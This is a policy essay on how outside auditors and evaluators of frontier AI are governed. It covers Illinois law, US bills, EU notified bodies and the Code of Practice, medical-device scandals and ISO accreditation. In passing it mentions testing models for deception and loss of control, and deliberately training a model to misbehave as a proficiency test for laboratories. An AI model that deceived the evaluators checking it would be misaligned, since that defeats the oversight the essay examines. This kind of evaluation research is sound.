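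Nobody accredits the outside auditors, so one that does poor work has no official recognition to lose. Illinois's audit provisions don't require a licence, create a list of approved firms or let the state reject a developer's choice of auditor in advance. The state's emergency management agency runs the reporting systems, publishes guidance and writes an annual report, so it could perhaps use its guidance to explain what competence means.

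### Access, publication and fines

The auditor has a legal right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The accord gives no such right to the evaluators inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer can still require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable where a leak could help someone steal a model, but a second auditor can't easily test the first one's conclusions if the first wasn't allowed to keep the evidence.

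Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. These grounds for redaction are much narrower than the "other non-public information" that OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove. But the developer makes the redactions, and the audit provisions give the auditor no right to publish its own version or to object publicly to a redaction.

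The audit provisions also set no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, and the 30 days start only when the developer receives it. If the audit is slow, the public might not learn until well into 2029 how a company behaved in 2028.

An unfavorable audit report has legal consequences in Illinois but not under the accord. The act requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so an auditor who reports a serious departure from that framework gives the attorney general evidence of a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the act.

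These fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer the audit duty covers. It is also no more than the price of one thorough audit, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save money. Bad publicity and the prospect of a second, larger fine would probably deter most companies from doing so. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the publicity will matter far more than the fine.

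Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois ones. A developer may comply with the act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must include requirements for incident reporting and independent audits that are at least as strict as the state's. The accord wouldn't qualify, since it doesn't require incident reporting and isn't a law, regulation or official guidance.

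### A clearinghouse and federal standards

Several groups have proposed ways to supply the missing checks on auditors. The most modest proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists, is a central clearinghouse for collecting and sharing information about AI evaluation. It could record which organisations have done which kinds of work, with what methods and for whom. A board looking for an auditor would then have more information than a firm's own website provides, and small but excellent evaluators would be easier to find.

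However, a developer that wants an easy audit could use the same records to find the most lenient firm. The clearinghouse would be much more useful if it vetted the organisations it listed, but it would then be a kind of accreditor and would need the staff and authority of one.

One of two quite different models proposed in Congress is the VET Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI systems, and an advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying the people and organisations that provide it. This would address the lack of definitions of a competent auditor and a proper audit. But developers could ignore the guidelines, and certification is of limited use if no one has to hire a certified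 auditor.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part before deploying their systems. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, whereas the largest single fine in Illinois is $3 million. Government testers don't depend on developers to renew their contracts. But they answer to politicians, who may want an American company to beat foreign rivals or a company they dislike to fail its test. The department would also have to compete with AI companies for staff.

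A president can act faster than Congress. The December deadlines took one meeting to set, and an administration could require a proper audit for federal contracts, which the largest developers would find hard to ignore. But the next president could cancel that requirement just as quickly, and building an auditing profession takes longer than one presidency.

### Supervised auditors

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the research institute AVERI, proposes the most complete set of rules for auditors. It recommends outside oversight of auditors, registers of their conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and limits on the other services they sell to the companies they audit.

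Each of these corresponds to something missing in Illinois:

- **Oversight** would mean that someone other than the client looks at finished audits. The usual model is the US regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies.
- **Conflict registers** would put an auditor's ties in one place over time. Readers could then see a pattern that single disclosures hide, such as three team members in a row leaving for the same developer.
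- **Cooling-off periods** would restrict job moves that the act, at most, requires an auditor to disclose.
- **Limits on non-audit work** would settle the question of the consulting contract, which the phrase "financial interest" leaves open.

The main weakness is that a field of a few hundred full-time specialists may be too small to support these arrangements. An oversight body would have to recruit from them, and cooling-off periods would bar some of the rest from any given audit.

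Funding is also a problem. If each of the accord's six signatories bought one $1 million audit a year, the market would be worth $6 million, or about $170,000 for each of METR's roughly 35 staff, before computing and office costs. That could support one organisation of METR's size, but not several competing ones. Auditors would therefore need grants or other work, and limits on non-audit services would rule out some of the most obvious customers. Prices would probably rise if audits became compulsory and more thorough, which is an argument for introducing the limits gradually. A sensible first step would be to ban auditors from reviewing controls they helped to design, and leave their other work unrestricted for now.

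Someone also has to impose the rules. A developer could write them into its auditor's contract, but it has little reason to make that auditor harder to influence. Illinois could amend SB 315 to include them before the first audits in 2028, which may be the quickest way to give any of them legal force.

### State-licensed verification organisations

Fathom, whose interviews with practitioners appeared in the first section, promotes a more ambitious scheme. A state would license private bodies called independent verification organisations. Each would develop its own way of checking AI systems, and developers could choose which organisation to use. The scheme draws on what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have called regulatory markets, in which the government decides what level of risk is acceptable and licensed private regulators compete to find the best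 way of keeping companies within it.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate such organisations for renewable three-year terms, after approving each one's plan for keeping risks acceptably low. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

Licensing is attractive because private bodies provide expertise and flexibility, while the state keeps the power to withdraw a licence. An organisation that could lose its whole business has a much larger *L* in the inequality than an Illinois auditor. But developers choose their verifier, so if two organisations have the same licence, the one that is easier to satisfy will attract more clients, and only the state can stop the other from lowering its standards too.

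The state would find it hard to notice this from results. Suppose it decides that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe should be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and licenses a verifier with five clients for three years. That makes 15 developer-years. A lax verifier whose clients run ten times the permitted risk, or 1 in 100 a year, would still get through its licence without a catastrophe with probability

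0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86%.

A good verifier would have a clean record about 98.5% of the time. The state therefore learns almost nothing from a clean record, and would have to examine near misses and repeat some of the verifier's tests. It would need its own experts to do this, although the scheme was partly meant to make them unnecessary.

### Early licences and legal protection

Critics worry that licensing verifiers now would entrench weak methods. Tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI, for example, no longer considers simple question-and-answer tests adequate for its models, but a state that had licensed verifiers a few years ago might well have built its rules around such tests. Licensed organisations would then have had a commercial interest in keeping those rules, and a newcomer with a better method would have had to persuade a regulator before it could sell anything.

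Supporters can reply that a licence need not fix any particular test. SB 813 provided for the attorney general to revoke a designation if changes in technology made an organisation's methods obsolete, and a three-year term forces a review in any case. Both safeguards depend on a regulator that can recognise an obsolete method and is willing to close down an established business for using one. Delay is also risky, because the six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December whether or not anyone licenses them, and those auditors' habits could become accepted practice by default. A short licence with a narrow scope, such as testing whether models help with cyberattacks, seems better than either a general licence or none.

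The objection about legal liability is more serious. A developer that may have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take precautions, and a legal shield weakens that reason. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. A $4 million precaution that halves the chance saves an expected $5 million, so it is worth taking. If certification lets the developer escape half of the damages, the same precaution saves only $2.5 million, and a company that considers only money won't take it.

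A verifier could solve this by refusing to certify any developer without the precaution, but only if it knows which precautions matter and insists on them. The shield would then be harmless in this case, and it would give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. But a verifier competing for clients has reasons not to insist, and injured people would bear the losses from its mistakes.

Lawmakers could offer developers something weaker than a full defence. For instance, a court could treat certification as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, but let the injured person prove otherwise. It could ignore the certification if the developer had misled the verifier. Alternatively, lawmakers could make verification compulsory without offering legal protection. Illinois took this approach with its audits, which developers must pay for whether or not they get anything in return.

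## The European Union's external evaluators and notified bodies

The European Union has long run a system much like the licensing scheme that California considered. Member states designate private organisations, called notified bodies, to check risky products such as lifts and pacemakers before sale, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own notified body. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends these checks to some AI systems. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU has a newer and looser arrangement in which developers who sign a code of practice promise to bring in outside evaluators.

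### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice on how to comply, published in July 2025. Its rules on evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

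Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can try to persuade the regulator that it complies in other ways, perhaps without using an outside evaluator.

Before a model goes on the EU market, signatories must have independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories repeat the assessment when something important changes and, with some exceptions, update it every six months for their most capable models.

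A developer may skip the outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This sensibly spares minor variants, and few flagship models will qualify. But the Code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and nothing in its definition stops a developer from comparing each new model with the last exempt one. Small gains could therefore accumulate, as ten successive gains of 2% compound to about 22%. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, receives a report on each model and would have to notice the cumulative gain.

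A developer may also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of evaluators to the AI Office. The exception is realistic because the field is so small. But it could also help a developer that offered terms too poor for any good evaluator to accept, so the AI Office should ask what terms the developer offered.

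### Qualifications, independence and access

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to access. The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds for members of evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field or having designed a widely used test. Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence".

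Under the Code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. This could cover more than the Illinois ban on financial interests. For instance, an evaluator that can't work without a developer's free computing might be operationally dependent on that developer. But dependence is a matter of degree, and the Code sets no threshold between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from OpenAI, which hardly depends on it, and one that gets 60%, which plainly does. Like the Illinois ban, the definition also doesn't mention stakes in an evaluator held by the developer's rivals.

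The Code gives evaluators fairly generous working conditions. They should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests. By comparison, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

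The word "appropriate" in the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice, the lowest of these three standards, as what developers of such models accept as best, so developers themselves set that standard. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to a level of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level they see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they see all of them and can retrain the model. They think the lowest level might be enough for a minor update, but a release decision that depends on the results may need the highest.

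After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, and publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators if they follow some basic rules. Signatories may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

The AI Office learns much more about external evaluations than the public does. It receives the developer's full report on the model, which explains why the developer chose the evaluator and what access it gave them. Evaluators can instead describe their access directly to the AI Office, which is better because the developer can't edit any complaint. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

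### The AI Office's scoring system

Somebody has to decide which evaluators meet these definitions. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the EU set up a group of vetted independent researchers to write standards for evaluations and keep them current. They wanted evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about the real world, reproducible, and easy for other institutions to run. The Code requires the first three. The AI Office has been drawing up its own criteria for evaluators.

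The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with experience of evaluating such models or a good record of writing about the subject. The office picked 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part in an online workshop on 15 July. Staff presented a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications, meaning knowledge of the risk and skill in testing for it, and on their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

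The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that participants mostly liked the proposal but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The financial criteria were bound to be difficult because evaluators are funded in different ways. METR takes no payment from developers but uses their free tokens, SecureBio charges some companies for its costs, and commercial firms depend on fees. A scale that gave full marks only to evaluators that take nothing from developers would favour those with rich donors, whose own ties Bak-Coleman and Gyges have criticised.

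How the AI Office combines the scores matters just as much. If one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, and another gets 6 for both, their averages are the same, but a reader should trust them for different things. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent evaluators from offsetting a conflict of interest with exceptional skill.

The office answered the participants' points during the workshop and in a report it published on 21 October. It says the report reflects its current view, which may change as the field develops. Even an informal scoring system would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could find nobody qualified. But the office will be scoring the most experienced organisations, which it naturally also wanted at its workshop.

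The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, a role the workshop did not cover. These experts could become the most important check on evaluators hired by developers, because a developer that picked a lenient evaluator would risk an official test with a different result. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

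The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, far more than the Illinois penalties. These fines fall on the developer, however, while a careless evaluator risks a bad score and the loss of future work.

### How a notified body gets its designation

Only a small share of high-risk AI systems need assessment by a notified body. These include AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and some biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical traits. Companies that sell AI for hiring or credit scoring, also high-risk uses under the Act, assess their own systems. Makers of biometric systems can often assess their own too if they follow all the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical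 standards that the EU recognises as a way of complying.

A testing or certification firm that wants to become a notified body for AI goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** The firm applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It lists the types of AI it wants to assess and attaches an accreditation certificate or other evidence of competence.
2. **Assessment.** The authority examines the firm's staff, independence, security and insurance. Under the European Union's *Article 28 Notifying authorities* (2024), a member state may give this job, and the later monitoring, to its national accreditation body.
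3. **Notification.** The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence. If nobody objects, it can start work.
4. **Monitoring.** The firm reports relevant changes, and the authority checks that it still meets the requirements. The Commission can investigate if it has doubts.
5. **Withdrawal.** The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. If it fails to act, the Commission can do so itself.

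A notified body must be independent of the developer, of others with an economic interest in the system and of the developer's competitors. AEF-1, Illinois and the Code don't require independence from competitors. A notified body may not do consultancy work that conflicts with its independence, so it couldn't advise on controls and then assess them. It can examine training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

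### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but the duties that would give notified bodies any AI work have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometrics, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

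The amendment also introduced the codes that authorities must use to state which products, biometric systems and technologies a body may assess, so designation for AI could hardly begin before the summer of 2026. To fill the gap, for 18 months from 27 July 2026 the amendment lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, provided that an authority has already checked the bodies' independence and competence. A count of bodies with an AI designation would therefore miss many that can assess AI.

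These product bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. If designation took 18 months, a body that applied on the last day would get it in July 2029, almost a year after manufacturers started to need it. The amendment is meant to speed up designation with a single application and a joint assessment under the AI Act and the product law, where the product law offers one.

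It also makes the Commission responsible for the pre-sale assessment of systems that the AI Office supervises, if they need a third-party check. These are mostly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and their developers should no longer control the choice of assessor. Other developers will still hire a notified body themselves, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused problems in the medical device industry.

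### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company and notified body, to assess its quality system, the routines meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

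TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested and never examined the company's business records. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in court that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

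TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess the quality system. Both points have some merit. A certificate for a quality system isn't a certificate for the product, and a fraudster who knows when an inspection is coming can fool a competent inspector. But the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. That inspection concerned saline implants and didn't expose the silicone fraud, although it would have given an alert assessor good reason to look more closely.

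The courts took more than ten years to decide what TÜV Rheinland owed the patients, and they disagreed. In Schmitt's case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim. In 2020 it accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients for breaching its duties, and sent a health insurer's case back to a lower court.

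French courts were eventually tougher on TÜV Rheinland. A court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.

The Court of Justice's rule is awkwardly circular, because surprise visits, product tests and purchase records are how an assessor would find evidence of fraud in the first place. The case also shows how little liability may deter. In the inequality from the first section, *L* was potentially huge. In 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million in provisional compensation to 20,000 women. But nobody in 1998 could have foreseen that order, and *p* was close to zero because visits were announced and products weren't tested.

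### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP deceived its notified body. In 2012 reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a medical journal, tested what would happen if a manufacturer was open about its product's faults. They invented a Chinese company and a metal hip implant similar in design to one that its maker had withdrawn in 2010 because too many had failed. Then they asked notified bodies in several countries about getting it approved.

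The reporters said a Czech body indicated that it was willing to approve the design, although their documents revealed its problems. A representative of another body told them that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. The reporters never obtained a final certificate, so a later check might still have stopped the implant. Their account is still strong evidence of how some notified bodies spoke to a prospective customer.

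A notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a manufacturer with a bad product needs to find only one lax body. There were about 80 bodies for medical devices in 2012. Suppose each had a 5% chance of being lax, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was lax would be

1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%.

With 50 bodies, the chance that at least one is lax would still be 92%. Cutting each body's chance of being lax to 1% works better, and lowers the figure for 80 bodies to 55%. That is still far too high if manufacturers can shop around freely, so regulators also have to restrict how manufacturers choose a body.

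### The reforms

The EU began by changing how national authorities assess the notified bodies they designate and supervise. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined these assessments, making it much harder for a country to be lenient with its own firms.

In the same year the Commission recommended surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every three years, by at least two auditors, who should also check a sample of recent products. Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the main medical device rules from May 2021, made surprise visits and sample tests compulsory but required a visit only once every five years. A manufacturer that committed fraud for nine years would receive about three surprise visits at the recommended rate, and possibly just one under the regulation.

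The regulation also made it harder for manufacturers to shop around among notified bodies. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose whether it has withdrawn an application elsewhere. An auditor should generally not lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Every notified body had to apply for designation again under the stricter rules.

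### Fewer bodies and longer queues

Roughly 80 bodies held designations in 2012, but many gave them up or lost them, and fewer than 60 were left by 2018. Only about 20 had a designation under the new regulation when it took effect in 2021. That number had risen to 51 by the time the EU was considering another revision of the rules, according to a Council of the European Union document.

Manufacturers of existing devices needed new certificates too, and long queues formed. By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed.

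The designation rules were not the only cause of this. The Council of the European Union's document also mentions that the requirements for devices became much stricter and that manufacturers were not ready for them. But a shortage of assessors was clearly part of the problem, and AI could easily have the same shortage in 2028.

In 2026 the EU gave notified bodies 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, and 120 days to audit the manufacturer's quality system, according to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*. The new rules should also give manufacturers better estimates of the cost. A company with a good product and a slow assessor will welcome the deadlines, but they could do harm when an assessor is taking longer because it has found something odd.

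### What designation secured

Before the reforms, designation ensured little more than that a body met basic entry requirements. TÜV Rheinland and the bodies that encouraged the fake hip manufacturer all had valid designations at the time. The joint assessments had a more visible effect, because bodies left the market or had to improve. They also made the designating authorities accountable.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body after designation, and can move to another when a contract ends. The shortage after 2021 probably did more to weaken their influence than any rule on independence, since a body with a year's worth of applicants can more easily risk losing a difficult client. But this independence depends on manufacturers facing long waits, and it disappears when the queue does. The device reforms don't show how much it matters who pays, because so much else changed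 at the same time. A later experiment in Gujarat tested that directly.

Scarcity also makes it harder for authorities to withdraw a body's designation, the most severe penalty. If 51 bodies had equal shares of the market, withdrawing one designation would leave about 2% of manufacturers looking for another body. If AI developers had only three bodies to choose from, also with equal shares, a third of them would have to look for another, and the authority would come under heavy pressure not to act. For the threat of withdrawal to be credible, the other bodies therefore need some spare capacity.

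The AI Act does not apply every lesson from medical device regulation. It does not itself require joint assessments of notified bodies. A medical device body that applies for an AI designation may undergo one under the device rules, but a firm that assesses only biometric systems may be subject only to the two-week or two-month period for objections. The Act also provides for periodic audits of developers but does not specify surprise visits.

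A surprise check of an AI system could be much cheaper than testing an implant. The assessor would take a copy of the model from a customer's installation, without warning the developer, and compare it with the approved version. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, the assessor could instead send both versions the same questions through an ordinary customer's account and look for differences larger than chance would explain.

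## Accredited certification and the British plan for an assurance profession

Most of the AI work that EU law will create for notified bodies starts in December 2027 or later. Accredited firms can already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for AI management systems. The standard covers companies that develop, supply or use AI, so even a bank that buys all its AI can get a certificate.

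Since July 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for the certifiers. The standard, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditors can use the two together to decide whether a certifier is fit to certify AI management systems.

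BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. It was the first certifier that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a BSI press release on ITWeb, adds that the Dutch accreditor RvA has accredited it too.

### What an accreditor checks

A form from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, shows what this judgement involves. The certifier lists where its own documents deal with each clause of the two standards, and NABCB's assessors then mark whether it complies and add comments.

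A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, and during an audit it may point out possible improvements, as long as it doesn't recommend a specific solution. If a related company has advised the client on its management system, the usual remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that system.

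These rules would stop the firm in Desai's example from certifying controls it had helped to design.

The clause on staff is just as relevant to AI. Certifiers must require staff to disclose any situation that could create a conflict of interest, and may not use those staff unless the certifier can demonstrate that there is no conflict. A certifier in METR's position, with an evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, would have had to show that the talks created no conflict, which is hard to do when Anthropic is the client.

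Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university level;
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- 24 hours of training in auditing;
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits, under supervision.

Team leaders need experience supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done so in 2025, so audits of information security systems count instead during a transition period of about two years.

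One year of AI-related work would not prepare an auditor to judge whether a frontier developer's test for deception is sound. The audit team must collectively understand machine learning and the fields of AI it is auditing, and it can bring in technical experts, but the requirements are mainly meant to produce people who can examine an organisation. That is reasonable for this kind of certificate, but meeting the requirements does not qualify someone to test models.

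Certification runs in three-year cycles. The certifier does a two-stage initial audit, returns at least once in each of the next two years for a surveillance audit, and repeats the full audit in the third. Between audits, the client must report matters that could affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples given include a change of ownership and a major change to its processes, but not the release of a new model.

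Before an audit, certifiers ask the client whether it will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. If they can't audit adequately without that information, they must tell the client that the audit can't take place until it arranges access. OpenAI's embedded assessors can publicly report what the company refused to show them, but nobody has required them to stop work if it refuses.

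However, outsiders learn far less from a certifier than from those assessors. A certifier has to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but must keep most of what it learns about the client confidential. Customers therefore can't tell a company that passed easily from one that only just passed, since both hold the same certificate.

The client also chooses the certifier and pays its fees. NABCB's form requires the certifier to evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but sets no limit on how much income may come from one client. Certifiers may combine an AI audit with audits of the client's other management systems. This saves time, but a certifier that sells a client several certificates loses more income if that client leaves.

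### Watching the auditors at work

A certifier could have excellent documents and still do careless audits, which an accreditor that reads only the documents would miss.

UKAS assessors observe certifiers at work. In autumn 2025 they were carrying out these witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. UKAS had also formed an advisory committee to define good certification in this field and hired technical specialists. Seven certifiers, including BSI and Desai's firm Schellman, were close to completing the accreditation process, and 12 more had applied.

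Witnessing audits is a good way for an accreditor to detect incompetence, because an auditor who doesn't understand how a client retrains its models will have trouble hiding this from an expert observer. It is much less useful for detecting leniency. The certifier and client must agree to the observer's presence in advance, so the auditors know which audit is being watched and can be stricter during it. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to the breast implant factory had a similar weakness, because the manufacturer knew when it would be inspected.

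A back-check of a randomly chosen finished audit would be harder to prepare for. It would cost nearly as much as the original audit, so an accreditor could afford only a few, but a few might be enough. If a hypothetical certifier with 40 clients a year was lenient with ten of them, three random back-checks would have about a 59% chance of including at least one of the ten. Over two years at the same rate, the chance would be about 83%. The repeat auditors would still have to notice the leniency, and the client might have fixed the problems in the meantime.

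ISO/IEC 42006 also requires a certifier to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, to cover losses caused by failures in the certification. This protects people who relied on the certificate, but it could also keep small certifiers from taking on the largest developers as clients, much as Brundage and colleagues expect heavy liability to do.

### What a certificate leaves out

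Suppose a developer's policy is to test how well each new model can help with cyberattacks and to have a senior manager review any score above 60%. A model scores 75%, and the manager approves its release after a ten-minute review. The records are complete, and staff followed the policy.

The certifier's audit must determine whether the company has identified the controls it needs, given its own risk assessment, and whether the system is effective. A good auditor could object that a review with no criteria for refusing a release is a weak control. But the auditor doesn't have to rerun the cyberattack test or find out whether the true score was 75% or 95%. The audit criteria also include the company's own procedures, which is a weakness of the accord's audit too.

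Under the standards, a certificate shows little about a product. Each certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Companies may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. An advertisement for an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" would break these rules, and the certifier would have to act, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the certificate. The audit also does not check whether the company obeys the law.

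A certificate can still be useful to a buyer. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of scheduling software may reasonably prefer the one that has had to assign responsibility for AI risks and show an outsider that it keeps records. For a frontier model, a certificate covers only a small part of what a buyer or regulator needs to know, because one dangerous ability could matter more than all the paperwork.

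### Accrediting laboratories that test AI

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, fits the work of model evaluators more closely. According to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a page by IAS, another accreditor, the assessment covers staff, methods, equipment and the validity of results. It also covers metrological traceability, meaning that a measurement can be linked to an accepted reference through a series of comparisons.

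At least one laboratory has been accredited to test AI. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reported that the South Korean institute added ISO/IEC TS 4213, on evaluating machine-learning performance, to its accredited scope. Its accreditor, KOLAS, assesses testing laboratories against the Korean version of ISO/IEC 17025, according to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*.

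So the general standard can accommodate AI, but TS 4213 was written for classification, where a model sorts items into categories and the tester already knows the right answers. If a system labels 940 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, two competent laboratories with the same images should both report 94%. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon is much harder, for three reasons.

**Unsettled methods.** An accreditor can easily check whether a laboratory follows an agreed method, but standards for testing generative AI are only beginning to appear. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* described the first international overview of AI system testing, which took five years to complete. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* reported that Singapore had proposed a further standard, ISO/IEC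 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. If that also took five years, it would be finished in about 2031. ISO/IEC 17025 does let laboratories use their own methods, provided they validate them. An evaluator would then need evidence that a low score reflects low ability rather than a poor choice of prompts or tools.

AI evaluators have no reference materials. A laboratory that measures lead in paint can check its equipment on a sample with a known lead content, but nobody has a model whose true ability to carry out cyberattacks is known. Laboratories could compare their results on a model whose weights are public and never change, but if they all used the same weak method, they would agree on the same wrong answer. A better exercise might be to train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see which laboratories discover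 it. However, that would test their skill at finding one planted fault, and a real model's faults may be quite different.

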